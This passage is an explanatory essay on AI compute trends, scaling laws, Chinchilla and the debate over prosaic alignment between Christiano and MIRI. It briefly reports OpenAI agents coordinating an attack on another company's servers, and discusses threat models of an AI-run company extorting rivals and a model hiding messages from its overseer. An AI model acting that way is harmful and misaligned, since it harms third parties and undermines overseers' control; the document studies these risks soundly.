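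Three years later Lyzhov (2021), in *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, argued that the fast trend had ended almost as soon as OpenAI published it. He counted about ten doublings between 2015 and 2018 and less than one in the three years after. A run that kept to the trend would have needed about 100 times the compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter language model from 2020, and would have cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. His figures were rough, and a reader pointed out that he had overestimated the compute used for DeepMind's AlphaStar about threefold by confusing single chips with boards that hold several. The correction didn't change his conclusion, because it made a recent run smaller.

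*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) used a larger set of 123 notable systems and proposed that training compute had followed two trends since 2010. For most systems, it doubled about every six months. Starting with AlphaGo in late 2015, large companies also trained a separate group of systems with around 100 times as much compute as the rest, and compute in this group doubled every 9.9 months.

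| Analysis | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei and Hernandez | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months |
| Lyzhov | 2018–2020 | Over 2 years |
| Sevilla and colleagues, regular systems | 2010–2022 | 5.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, large-scale systems | 2015–2022 | 9.9 months |

The estimated doubling time depends more on the period chosen than on errors in the compute estimates. When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their data to roughly the years that Amodei and Hernandez studied, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months. AlphaGo Zero, in 2017, used far more training compute than almost any earlier system, and GPT-3 used only about 1.5 times as much three years later. A trend line is therefore steep if it ends at AlphaGo Zero and nearly flat if it starts there.

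Sevilla and colleagues were unsure whether large-scale systems formed a separate group. They first picked out these systems by eye, then chose a statistical threshold that selected the same ones. Other reasonable thresholds gave doubling times of 10.3 to 11.6 months, so the estimated growth rate does not depend much on the threshold, but this does not establish that there are two groups. When they fitted a single trend instead, compute doubled about every four months until December 2017 and every five months after that. They preferred two trends because the single trend had failed to predict training compute after 2017, and because companies had suddenly begun to spend much more. The large-scale estimate uses 16 systems and has a 95% confidence interval of 7.7 to 17.1 months, and the slower growth may be noise.

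If the slowdown was real, it had several possible causes. Chips were scarce from 2020 to 2022, budgets were limited, and companies may have kept some large models secret. Engineering at this scale was also hard, and mistakes were expensive to correct. After training GPT-3, OpenAI found that a bug had left some test material in the training data, and decided it could not afford to retrain the model.

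### Scaling laws for text

More compute is a reason for concern only if it makes networks more capable. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, tested how much more data helps in translation, word prediction, image classification and speech recognition. The team, at Baidu, divided each training set into pieces of increasing size, each about twice as large as the last. For each piece they searched for the network that made the fewest errors on new examples. In every field the error followed a power law:

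ε(m) = αm^β

Here m is the number of training examples and β is a negative number that sets how fast the error falls. Theory had mostly predicted −0.5 or −1. The measured values were closer to zero: −0.066 for word prediction, −0.128 for translation, and about −0.3 for speech and images. Doubling the data cut image errors by about 19% and word-prediction loss by about 4%. At that rate, halving the word-prediction loss would take nearly 39,000 times as much data. Better network designs reduced the error at every size but did not change β.

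The power law did not hold for very small datasets. With fewer than about 25 images per category, the image classifiers did no better than guessing, so an experiment on that scale would have given no sign of the steady improvement that came with more data. For very large datasets, Hestness and colleagues expected the error to reach a lower limit, since some labels are wrong and some outcomes are unpredictable, but they never reached this limit on real tasks.

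Kaplan and colleagues studied transformers that predict text and extended the laws to model size and compute. Their loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The unit is the nat. With enough data, the loss depended on the number of parameters N as follows:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Kaplan and colleagues found that doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by about 5%. The loss also follows a power law in compute, with an exponent of 0.050, so ten times as much compute lowers it by about 11%. The models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the fit was good over the whole range. The exact arrangement of layers mattered little. The researchers cautioned that a smooth fall in loss can hide abrupt changes in what a model can do.

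"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) noted that its laws could not all be true. The law for compute predicts that the loss keeps falling as compute grows, but the law for data sets a lower limit on the loss for any given amount of text. Under the paper's recommended way of using compute, data grows so slowly that the predicted loss eventually falls below this limit. The paper estimated that this would happen at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a trillion parameters, though these figures could be about ten times too high or too low, and concluded that the laws must fail at or before that point.

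### One form of law for images, video and captions

Kaplan and colleagues did not know which of their findings depended on language. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) trained transformers on images, video, captioned images and mathematics problems. They turned each kind of data into a sequence of tokens and trained the models to predict the next one. A 32 by 32 pixel image, for example, became 3,072 tokens, with three tokens per pixel for its red, green and blue values. For captioned images, they joined a caption of up to 128 tokens to the image's 3,072.

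One formula fitted all of these data:

L(x) = L∞ + (x₀/x)^α

Here x can be the number of parameters or the amount of compute, and L∞, x₀ and α are fitted separately for each kind of data. L∞ is the irreducible loss, which would remain however large the model became. Even a perfect model could not be certain of the next pixel, because many different images begin the same way. The other term is the reducible loss, which a larger model can lower. It estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true data and the model's predictions, a measure that Gao and colleagues used for language models. This interpretation assumes that a transformer with unlimited size and data could match the true distribution exactly.

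The fit for 32-by-32 images shows why the distinction matters:

L(N) = 2.20 + (N/63)^−0.13

With 10⁸ parameters, N/63 is about 1.59 million, and raising it to the power −0.13 gives a reducible loss of 0.156. The total loss is about 2.36. With 10⁹ parameters, the reducible loss is 0.116 and the total is about 2.32. Increasing the parameters tenfold therefore lowers the total loss by less than 2%, but it lowers the reducible loss, the only part any model could improve, by 26%.

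The same calculation for other kinds of data gives very different returns on size:

| Kind of data | Irreducible loss (nats per token) | α for model size | Fall in reducible loss with 10 times the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | None found | 0.070 | 15% |
| Images, 8 by 8 pixels | 3.12 | 0.24 | 42% |
| Images, 32 by 32 pixels | 2.20 | 0.13 | 26% |
| Video | 1.01 | 0.24 | 42% |
| Images, given the caption | 2.0 | 0.16 | 31% |
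| Captions, given the image | None found | 0.039 | 9% |
| Mathematics problems | 0.28 | 0.16 | 31% |

The team could not estimate a lower limit on the loss for text and captions because even the largest models were too far from any such limit. The percentages in these rows therefore refer to the whole loss.

To test whether the last small improvements in loss were useful, Henighan and colleagues trained the image models further to classify small ImageNet pictures. Classification kept improving with model size, following a power law, even for models whose loss on predicting pixels had almost stopped falling. A developer who looked only at the total loss could have concluded that larger models were no longer getting better.

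"Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling" also measured how much information models used from images to predict captions, and from captions to predict images. The loss on a caption was about 8 nats lower when the model had the matching image than when it had a blank one. A word carries about 3.4 nats, so a small image gave the best models about as much information as two or three words. Models that produced images from captions used about 10% of the information in the text. This share grew only with the logarithm of model size, and doubling it would have required about 3 trillion parameters. Without extra training on blank inputs, the estimate came out about twice as large because those inputs were so unlike the models' training data.

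The mathematics results bear on distributional shift because the models were tested on problems harder than those in training. Larger models did better on these problems, but only because they had learned the training problems better. Models of different sizes with the same training loss did about equally well on the harder problems.

### How Chinchilla changed the advice on model size and data

A developer with a fixed compute budget must trade model size against the amount of training data. Kaplan and colleagues found that, for a compute budget C, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the amount of data as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer should therefore make the model about 5.4 times as large and train it on 1.9 times as much text. They wrote that "big models may be more important than big data." Henighan and colleagues found model-size exponents near 0.7 for images,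 video and mathematics, and gave the same advice.

This advice turned out to be wrong for text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 language models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, so with ten times the compute, a model should be about 3.2 times as large and train on about 3.2 times as much text.

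DeepMind tested this with Chinchilla, a model that used about as much training compute as its earlier Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and, according to *EfficientLLM* (2025), about 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. The 6ND rule puts Gopher's training compute at about 5,800 petaflop/s-days and Chinchilla's at about 6,800. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher. It also took less compute to run, because each token passed through a quarter as many parameters.

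Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that became a rule of thumb. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts the ratio for Gopher and GPT-3 at only one or two. It attributes the mistake in the earlier advice to relying on losses from early in training, which made large models with short training look better than they were. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, re-examined the Chinchilla result in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They found that one of Hoffmann and colleagues' three estimates was flawed, but that it agreed with the other two once corrected. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that Chinchilla's guidance held up.

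The correction nearly removes the contradiction that Kaplan and colleagues had noticed. If data grow with compute as C^0.5, their law for data predicts a loss that falls as C^−0.048, almost the same as the C^−0.050 of their law for compute. They had described the level of compute at which they expected the contradiction to appear as many orders of magnitude away, but two years later Chinchilla's training compute was within a factor of two of it.

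Hoffmann and colleagues studied only text, so their result does not directly overturn the advice for images and video. But Henighan and colleagues had also estimated the best model size from the losses of unfinished runs, and this shared method may partly explain why their exponents were similar across modalities. The formulas predicted loss well, but people who followed the advice drawn from them misallocated much of their compute.

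### From compute growth to urgent safety work

In *AI and Compute*, OpenAI argued that even a reasonable chance of rapid progress made it critical to start work on safety and misuse at once. More compute seemed to lead predictably to better performance in many fields, and the growth in compute could continue for several years. The largest training runs used hardware that cost only a few million dollars, while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware. Companies could also move chips to training from the larger task of running finished models. OpenAI acknowledged that past trends could not show how long the growth would last.

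Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, thought the same data could support the opposite expectation, that progress would slow down fairly soon, at a level people would find disappointing. Researchers already knew how much AI had improved, so if the improvement had taken far more compute than they realized, each unit of compute had achieved less than they thought. Very fast growth in compute is also harder to sustain. He compared AI with drug development, where observers treat rising spending for the same output as bad news. If AI needs some fixed amount of compute to match the human brain, faster growth would still reach that amount sooner, but he doubted that anyone could make this argument convincing.

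Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, estimated that the growth could continue for 3.5 to 10 years at most. Compute per training run grew about tenfold a year, but the price of compute fell much more slowly, so the cost of the largest run rose tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million. A company able to spend $20 billion on one experiment would reach its limit in about four years. The US government would reach its limit in five or six years if it spent 1% of national output, or $200 billion. Much cheaper specialized chips might add three or four years.

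Carey did not find this reassuring, because another 3.5 years of the trend would have been enough to pass some striking milestones. One was the computation needed to simulate a human brain through 18 years of childhood. At a middle estimate of 10¹⁸ operations a second, this comes to about 7 million petaflop/s-days, which the trend would have passed before private funding ran out. Estimates of this total range from 200 petaflop/s-days, which AlphaGo Zero had already exceeded, to 7 × 10¹³. The comparison also assumes that a program could learn as efficiently as a child.

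Garfinkel was right that the pace would not last, and it slowed well before Carey's limits applied. Lyzhov estimated that GPT-3 cost $5 million to $12 million, far below what a large company could afford. The scaling laws also support Garfinkel's point about returns, at least for loss, since each 11% reduction takes ten times as much compute. His expectation of disappointing progress has held up less well, since by July 2026 OpenAI's agents could organize an attack on another company's servers. Neither reply refuted the case for early safety work, which needed only a reasonable chance that capabilities would grow quickly.

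### Training compute and capability in 2026

The Chinchilla ratio gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but a company also pays each time someone uses the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes how developers now deliberately train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. This takes more compute than necessary to reach a given loss, but makes the finished model cheaper to run. Parameter count is therefore now a poor guide to both training compute and ability.

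Training compute has become a less reliable guide to ability. Epoch AI found that OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than the earlier and less capable GPT-4.5. A likely reason is that OpenAI gained more from extra reinforcement learning on a smaller model than it would have from a larger initial training run on text. This does not mean that OpenAI needed less compute overall, because the estimate excludes the experiments that led to GPT-5 and the compute used to run it after training. But the finding complicates any rule that identifies dangerous models by their training compute, since a newer model can be more capable than an older one despite using less.

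## Whether safety research should assume scaled-up present methods

The growth of training compute left safety researchers to decide whether to focus on existing methods. If companies can reach very capable AI by enlarging the kinds of network they already build, some lessons from experiments on today's networks should last, but those experiments may teach researchers little if advanced AI depends on ideas nobody has had yet. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from people's comparisons, argued in November 2016 that research should concentrate on enlarged versions of existing methods.

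### Prosaic alignment, agent foundations and product safety

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. Christiano called an AGI "prosaic" if its builders needed no fundamentally new ideas about the nature of intelligence. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people want it to pursue. Prosaic alignment is alignment research that assumes advanced AI will come from scaling up existing methods.

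Agent foundations, MIRI's mathematical research on idealized agents, does not assume that advanced AI will come from scaling up present methods. MIRI's stated principle is to start with the long-term problems that researchers understand least, since those probably need the most work and could change how people see all the others. One such problem is how an agent should reason about a larger world that contains it.

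Safety work on deployed products has a shorter horizon than prosaic alignment. A company that trains a chatbot not to give dangerous medical advice wants that chatbot to behave well for its current users. Researchers in prosaic alignment ask whether the same training would still work on a system that is better than its overseers at finding loopholes. Research on RLHF can therefore belong to either kind of work, depending on what the researcher wants to know. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 paper by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, describes a solution as unsatisfactory in the long term if it works only because the system doesn't know some discoverable fact or can't think of a particular strategy.

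### Christiano's argument

Christiano's case has four steps:

1. People might build AGI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence.
2. If they did so soon, they would not know how to align it.
3. The work of building it would not necessarily show them how.
4. Alignment research should therefore give this case priority.

Christiano put the chance of a prosaic AGI at more than 10%. Over the previous thirty years, learning algorithms with plenty of data and computation had done surprisingly well compared with programs whose designers tried to work out how to think. A sceptic could object that if the chance is not far above 10%, safety researchers would probably be preparing for the wrong kind of AI. Christiano replied that any AGI will probably share techniques with a prosaic one, and so share some of its problems.

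He also thought timing was a reason to work on the prosaic case. He guessed that an hour of alignment research is worth perhaps ten times as much if AGI arrives within 15 years, because fewer people will have worked on the problem by then. An AGI that arrives early is also more likely to be prosaic. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an early arrival is 20%. The early case then contributes 0.2 × 10 = 2 to the expected value of an hour's work, and the late case 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the early case accounts for 71% of the total. This result depends heavily on his guess, since the two cases would count equally if the factor were four instead of ten.

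Christiano expected developers to train a prosaic AGI by reinforcement learning, which needs a reward that a computer can easily calculate. He imagined a company run entirely by such a system, with profit as the reward. The company might outcompete those run by people, but it might also influence governments and extort its rivals, and nobody had a way to make the system represent the shareholders' real interests. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, later objected that an agent does not necessarily want reward. He described reward as a signal that changes how the agent thinks, and argued that well-chosen rewards might produce a mind that carries out human wishes. Christiano agreed that training need not produce an agent that seeks reward, but answered that nobody knew how to choose rewards with the effect Turner hoped for.

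People could also allow powerful systems to act only under close supervision. Christiano thought this might work for a while. But anyone who dropped the restrictions would gain an economic advantage, and a few defectors could overtake a careful majority.

Christiano argued that building a prosaic AGI would not take researchers from having no idea how to proceed to having a solution, because such a system by definition contains no surprises about how intelligence works. This is the least intuitive part of his argument, since engineers normally learn from what they build, and he accepted that having the system in front of them might let researchers work several times faster. He also put a limit on how much efficiency they lose by starting early. Suppose the right approach depends on some unknown detail of the future system, and the most likely version of that detail has probability p. Researchers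 can assume that version, so knowing the answer in advance would speed up their work by a factor of at most 1/p. If p is one quarter, waiting for the answer makes them at most four times as efficient.

Later events only partly support him. Researchers developed learning from comparisons before they applied it to large language models, so useful work could begin early. But OpenAI did not learn that its agents would work together to attack another company until it had built very capable agents and run them in large numbers.

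### The dispute over "messy" AI

Some MIRI researchers accepted much of this but rejected the conclusion, because they thought that aligning a prosaic AGI was probably impossible and that people first had to understand intelligence much more deeply. Christiano answered that claims of impossibility are hard to establish, since they must rule out every approach anyone might think of. He added that if the problem was impossible, proof would be extremely valuable, because it would show that nobody could catch up on alignment after building AGI and that safety would depend on agreements not to build it.

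Jessica Taylor, the MIRI researcher who led the 2016 paper, attributed the dispute to different intuitions about "messy" AI, which a training procedure or brute-force search finds, and "principled" AI, which its designers derive from a theory such as probability theory. She thought the two camps agreed about the danger, since both accepted Bostrom's orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses and expected that patching one failure in a system with the wrong goals would only lead it to fail in another way.

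In Taylor's account, the MIRI side believed that simple, undiscovered principles can underlie something that looks messy. Ordinary AI research tends to make such puzzles easy to miss. If engineers train a neural network to guess whether mathematical statements are true, the network may guess well, but the engineers still won't know how to reason under uncertainty about mathematics. When a program is built on understood principles, people can explain its behavior. For instance, a chess program that searches through moves and replies picks a move for much the same reason a careful player would.

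Christiano suspected that good reasoning might be as messy as biology, with a few large principles and many details. The success of deep learning suggested to him that learning is the most effective way for machines to acquire good rules of reasoning. He also thought that safety researchers, as a small part of the AI field, are unlikely to invent a better kind of AI than everyone else. They therefore need a method for turning whatever works into an equally capable aligned version, which will not be used if it costs far more than its rivals.

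Taylor was somewhat optimistic about Christiano's approach and pessimistic about the alternatives, though she thought his approach had a weakness, because finding one good AI design may be much easier than finding a procedure that makes any design safe. Wei Dai, who replied to her, was more pessimistic than either side. He doubted that researchers would find a neat proof of impossibility. He thought aligned systems would more likely take longer to build and cost more for many messy reasons, so safety researchers would have no single obstacle to point to.

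### Yudkowsky's critique of amplification

A general argument for prosaic alignment is easier to accept if someone has a plausible method, and Christiano's main proposal at the time was amplification. In amplification, many copies of a system that imitates a person each work briefly on part of a hard question, and together they give a better answer than one copy could. A new network then learns to imitate the whole group, and the process repeats with copies of the new network.

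In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that good parts do not guarantee a good whole. He imagined a group of AI copies, each working for one day, long enough to learn algebra, that together had to invent an advanced method for training neural networks. No copy would understand the method, so none could tell whether the group was using it for good or ill. Yudkowsky compared them to honest clerks carrying out the steps of a program they cannot read. Christiano replied that misalignment comes from particular optimization pressures, not simply from combining parts. He hoped to start with weak systems free of those pressures and combine them without adding any. He thought he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far people can break difficult thinking into pieces, and proposed to settle the question with experiments on simple tasks.

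Christiano had offered AlphaGo as a model for amplification because its network learns from moves that a search program has improved. Yudkowsky pointed out that Go has a fixed rule for who wins, which keeps each round of improvement on course, while a group of imitated people has only its own judgement. Christiano accepted that amplification could do no better than letting a person think for a very long time, but he thought this would produce good enough answers.

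Yudkowsky liked imitation because it seemed to avoid a difficulty with rewards. A developer can reward a program for solving a Rubik's cube and check that it does so, but it is much harder to check that the program does nothing else, such as secretly using the computer's memory to transmit phone signals. A perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would have no such hidden behavior. But Yudkowsky argued that a system capable of perfect imitation would have to be at least as clever as the person, and so would already be dangerous, while an imperfect imitation might no longer rule out hidden behavior. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was not realistic. He planned to have a more capable overseer inspect the weaker system's internal workings and to search for situations in which it would behave badly, and he called both hard problems.

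In the discussion that followed, a reader quoted Yudkowsky's broader reason for doubting that systems built with present methods could be aligned at all. Natural selection favored humans who left many descendants, yet people do not have that as their explicit goal, and they use birth control. Training might fail at inner alignment in the same way. Christiano thought the comparison showed that the problem exists but gave little evidence of how hard it is. He argued that evolution did nothing to prevent the mismatch, while developers can train a system on cases where the intended goal and its substitutes lead to different behavior, and can use another system of nearly equal ability to guide the training. He suspected that making an AI accept correction was closer to breeding an animal for docility than to giving it one exact goal.

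Yudkowsky concluded that amplification would not work unless someone already had an aligned superintelligence. He still recommended giving Christiano as much money as Christiano could use, and admitted that no MIRI paper showed how to align an AGI either. His critique addresses one method, so it weakens the hope of quick success more than the claim that the prosaic case matters. Both men thought it would be dangerous to build AGI with present methods and no solution to alignment. Christiano regarded work on most agent-foundations problems as "procrastinating on the key difficulties", since he expected the same obstacles to appear there too. He thought the theory would mainly help developers who gave up large-scale machine learning, and that giving it up would seriously handicap them.

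### MIRI's machine-learning agenda

MIRI had begun to test the prosaic assumption before Christiano published his argument. In May 2016 it announced that half its team (Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch) would spend most of their time for at least a year studying what would follow if techniques like those of present machine learning succeeded in creating AGI. It credited Christiano and Yudkowsky with many of the initial ideas. In *Ask MIRI Anything (AMA)*, an online question session, researchers said they gave priority to the kinds of AI that looked most promising, and they thought deep learning looked more promising than hand-written symbolic programs.

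*Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a set of slides for a talk that August, lists three assumptions. The first is that future AI might be substantially similar to present machine learning. The second is that AGI might arrive within 20 years, and that focusing on that possibility is useful. The third is that researchers could make progress on AI that carries out limited tasks, such as curing cancer or building a million houses, without first learning everything that people value. *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case* calls the scenario relatively pessimistic, because it leaves little time for alignment research and produces AI based on technology hardly more principled than deep learning.

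The agenda had eight topics, several of which overlap with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Some were about keeping people informed. A system rewarded for good stories might plagiarize one or hide a message in it, so Taylor and colleagues wanted the system to help its overseer notice this. Others were about how a system behaves without supervision. MIRI's example is a cooking robot that finds the fridge nearly empty and has to decide whether to cook the cat. One solution is for the robot to detect that it is uncertain whether cats are food, and ask. Another is for it to treat only typical examples as food, since leaving out some edible things is safer than including the cat.

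For the robot that asks, Taylor and colleagues started from an existing mathematical framework called KWIK, short for "knows what it knows". In each round i the learner sees an input xᵢ. The true answer is yᵢ = h*(xᵢ), a number between 0 and 1, and the learner knows that the true rule h* belongs to some set H. It has two options:

- It can give an estimate ŷᵢ. If |ŷᵢ − yᵢ| > ε, it loses the game.
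- It can declare the case ambiguous. It then sees the result of a coin flip that comes up 1 with probability yᵢ.

The learner should never make a serious mistake, and it should not declare too many cases ambiguous. If H, the set of rules it considers, is small and finite, the learner can keep a list of the rules that are still plausible, answer when they nearly agree and ask when they don't. This guarantees that it makes no serious mistakes, which is the kind of guarantee MIRI wanted. But the method works only when H is simple and contains the true rule. A neural network can represent an enormous range of rules, and nobody can be sure that one of them is exactly what people mean by "food".

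The agenda did not last long. In MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), Soares graded the previous year's progress on a scale from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable). He gave error tolerance a 1 and value specification a 2, although he had predicted a 3 for each. MIRI counted most of the machine-learning work under these two headings. Reasoning under logical uncertainty, an agent-foundations topic, got a 5. The comparison is a little unfair, since the machine-learning work had begun only in the middle of the year.

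The grades did not fit well with MIRI's expectations about AI. In the same update, MIRI gave more weight to AGI arriving before 2035 and to AGI resembling present machine learning. One reason was AlphaGo, which had shown that existing techniques, given plenty of computation, met surprisingly few obstacles in a game as difficult as Go. Yet MIRI (2017) reported in July that Taylor and LaVictoire had left, and MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) says that the institute had reduced its work on the agenda because the problems seemed "less obviously tractable" than its other research.

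*2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity*, an outside assessment, suggests that the change was smaller in practice than in MIRI's announcements. Its author had thought the move towards machine learning was a mistake, but found that most of MIRI's published work was still on agent foundations.

### MIRI's turn to policy

MIRI moved towards programming in 2017 without accepting the prosaic assumption that safety research should plan for scaled-up present methods. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) described research that aimed to replace gradient descent, the usual way of training networks, with a method that people could understand and direct from the start. He thought that an AGI built on principles similar to those of present systems would be too opaque to align, even after major progress in making such systems robust. The new methods did not need to match existing ones on speed or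 cost, and Soares did not expect them to classify images anytime soon.

Soares called the purpose of this work "deconfusion", by which he meant learning to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. His example was infinity, which puzzled the best mathematicians of 1700 but students now handle easily because later mathematicians supplied better concepts. MIRI kept most of the technical details private, partly to avoid helping others build AGI sooner, so outsiders could not judge how well the research was going.

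In December 2020 Soares wrote that this effort had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, quotes Soares in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* and writes that MIRI, after a period of looking for better plans, made policy and public communication its main priorities. Its chief policy aim became an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. MIRI continued to support some technical research, and one staff member dissented, arguing that the institute could contribute more through research than through public campaigns.

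Bourgon gives two reasons for the change. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, released in 2022 and 2023, impressed some MIRI staff more than they had expected and made it seem more plausible that people could build a catastrophic AGI with few or no further advances in algorithms. The public and politicians had also been more receptive to warnings than MIRI had expected. In a late 2023 poll of most MIRI researchers, the median estimate was that AGI would arrive in nine years.

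MIRI came to accept the first step of Christiano's argument but still rejected the last. It had tried for about a year to do research that assumed scaled-up present methods, and found the problems hard. That is weak evidence that the problems are insoluble, because three people worked on them without large language models to study. Christiano had foreseen the policy conclusion, writing in 2016 that if prosaic alignment was infeasible, people would have to rely on coordination.

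### GPT-3 and the scaling hypothesis

In 2016 Christiano could say only that AGI without new ideas was conceivable. GPT-3 later gave his supporters a concrete case to cite. OpenAI had made it more than 100 times as large as GPT-2 without changing the basic design, and it could do new tasks after seeing a few examples in its input, with no further training. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen generalized from this result in his 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*. The strong form of the hypothesis is that once researchers have a network design that scales well, they can train ever larger versions on varied data, and more sophisticated behavior will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all of that data.

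Branwen argues that a small model can reduce its prediction loss by learning which words are common, and a somewhat larger one by learning grammar. The remaining errors occur where the next word depends on facts, on what a character in a story wants or on the steps of an argument, so a model has to learn something about these to keep improving. The scaling laws cannot establish this last claim because they do not show which abilities come with a given loss.

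GPT-3 also changed the problem that prosaic alignment had to solve. Christiano had pictured an agent trained by reinforcement learning from the start. GPT-3 learned by predicting human writing, so it contained a good deal of information about what people want before anyone gave it a reward. Researchers could also use a language model to test ideas about oversight that they could only have speculated about with a boat-racing agent. Developers have since added large amounts of reinforcement learning to such models, which makes Christiano's picture relevant again.

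Critics of the strong scaling hypothesis reject it for different reasons. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that networks of this kind pick up statistical patterns without forming a reliable model of the world, and must be combined with explicit symbolic reasoning. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, proposed in 2022 that machines should learn to predict abstract descriptions of the world and use them to plan, and he does not expect next-word prediction to produce human-level intelligence. If either is right, AGI will require at least one new idea. But LeCun's design would still be a neural network trained by gradient descent, and much of what researchers learn about misdirected objectives would carry over to it. Only a radically different kind of AI would make most prosaic research irrelevant, so Christiano's case never depended entirely on the strong scaling hypothesis.

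### Counting papers and events

If the field came to share the prosaic assumption, its publications and institutions should reflect the change. A dataset published in 2026 lists 323 AI safety events from 2005 to June 2026, including grants, papers and the founding of organizations. Foundations and strategy, a category that includes agent foundations, philosophy and forecasting, fell from 67% of recorded events in 2005 to 2013 to 6% in 2024 to 2026, while technical safety rose to about 60%.

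The 67% for the first period is six of only nine events, and the 6% for the last period is about five of 82, not counting grants. The amount of work on foundations therefore hardly declined, and its share fell because much more work of other kinds appeared. The dataset's author warns that event counts reflect how much was collected rather than how much happened, and that recent years were searched much more thoroughly.

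The author also counted papers by searching their titles and summaries for key phrases, once for RLHF and related methods and once for AI safety in general:

| Year | Papers on RLHF and related methods | Papers on AI safety in general |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 25 | 351 |
| 2022 | 43 | 427 |
| 2023 | 275 | 890 |
| 2024 | 1,010 | 2,191 |
| 2025 | 1,777 | 3,813 |

RLHF papers increased 71-fold in four years, while safety papers increased about 11-fold. But a phrase search doesn't show why people wrote those papers. RLHF became the usual way to turn a language model into a product, and many of the 1,777 papers may be about making chatbots more useful, without any concern for AGI. The author concludes that RLHF stopped being a safety topic because it succeeded. If so, the steepest rise in the table is partly a rise in ordinary engineering. The search undercounts work on agent foundations, which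 hardly appears before 2024 because few authors used the phrase.

Other surveys of the literature define the field differently. Helen Toner and Ashwin Acharya, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in 2022, used groups of papers linked by citations and found eight with substantial work on robustness, interpretability (the study of how networks reach their outputs) or the learning of rewards. In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reviewed mostly peer-reviewed research and found a great deal of practical work on the problems of current systems. Much of that literature grew out of ordinary computer science, and the researchers behind it had never worked on agent foundations. The turn from theory to experiment therefore describes the community around MIRI, Christiano and their funders better than it describes everyone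 who works to make AI safer.

AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016 and 2022. The share of respondents who thought society should give AI safety research more priority than it did rose from about half to 69%. The answers show growing concern but not which approach the researchers preferred, because the question did not distinguish prosaic alignment from other safety work.

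### Funding, companies, ChatGPT or scale

Money is an obvious alternative to scale as an explanation. The fund Open Philanthropy increased its spending on technical safety from $1.19 million in 2015 to $43.2 million in 2017, according to the 2026 dataset, though $30 million of the 2017 total was a single grant to OpenAI. A 2024 study of the field's culture by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describes how online forums, career advice and prize competitions helped a community grow and reproduce its ideas. The community has roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Such funders and advisers can steer newcomers towards one approach.

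Yet funding explains some of the changes poorly. The dataset records only about $1 million in grants specifically for interpretability, although the number of papers published on it each year rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025. Grants for testing models' dangerous abilities came mostly in 2024 and 2025, after organizations had begun the work. MIRI did not give up its research for lack of funds either. It raised $5.8 million in 2017, more than two and a half times its 2016 total, while it was reducing its machine-learning agenda. At the end of 2024, after its turn to policy, it had enough reserves for about two years, according to *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update*.

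Companies had more direct influence, because they owned the largest models and employed many of the people who studied them. Industry accounts for 26% of the dataset's events from 2024 to 2026. A researcher at a company that trains language models has good reasons to study them, whatever form AGI takes. Company hiring probably explains much of the growth in RLHF papers, but it does not explain why MIRI, which sold no products, already expected in 2017 that AGI would resemble present systems.

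Safety research grew faster after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. The number of safety papers rose by 22% in 2022, 108% in 2023 and 146% in 2024. ChatGPT made politicians and the public more willing to listen, which was part of Bourgon's case for MIRI's new strategy. But it came too late to have started the turn to existing methods. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, MIRI's machine-learning agenda and Christiano's argument all date from 2016, and AI Impacts conducted its 2022 survey in the summer, before ChatGPT's release.

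In 2016 the largest language models were still years away. The first researchers to adopt the prosaic assumption, that advanced AI could come from scaling up present methods, were responding to the success of deep learning in general and AlphaGo in particular. Larger models then made the assumption look more plausible. Scale is the most convincing explanation for why former doubters came to accept it, since MIRI staff themselves cite GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The size of the field owes more to ChatGPT, and to the companies and governments that began to fund safety work once the public was using these models.

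## Networks that join images and text

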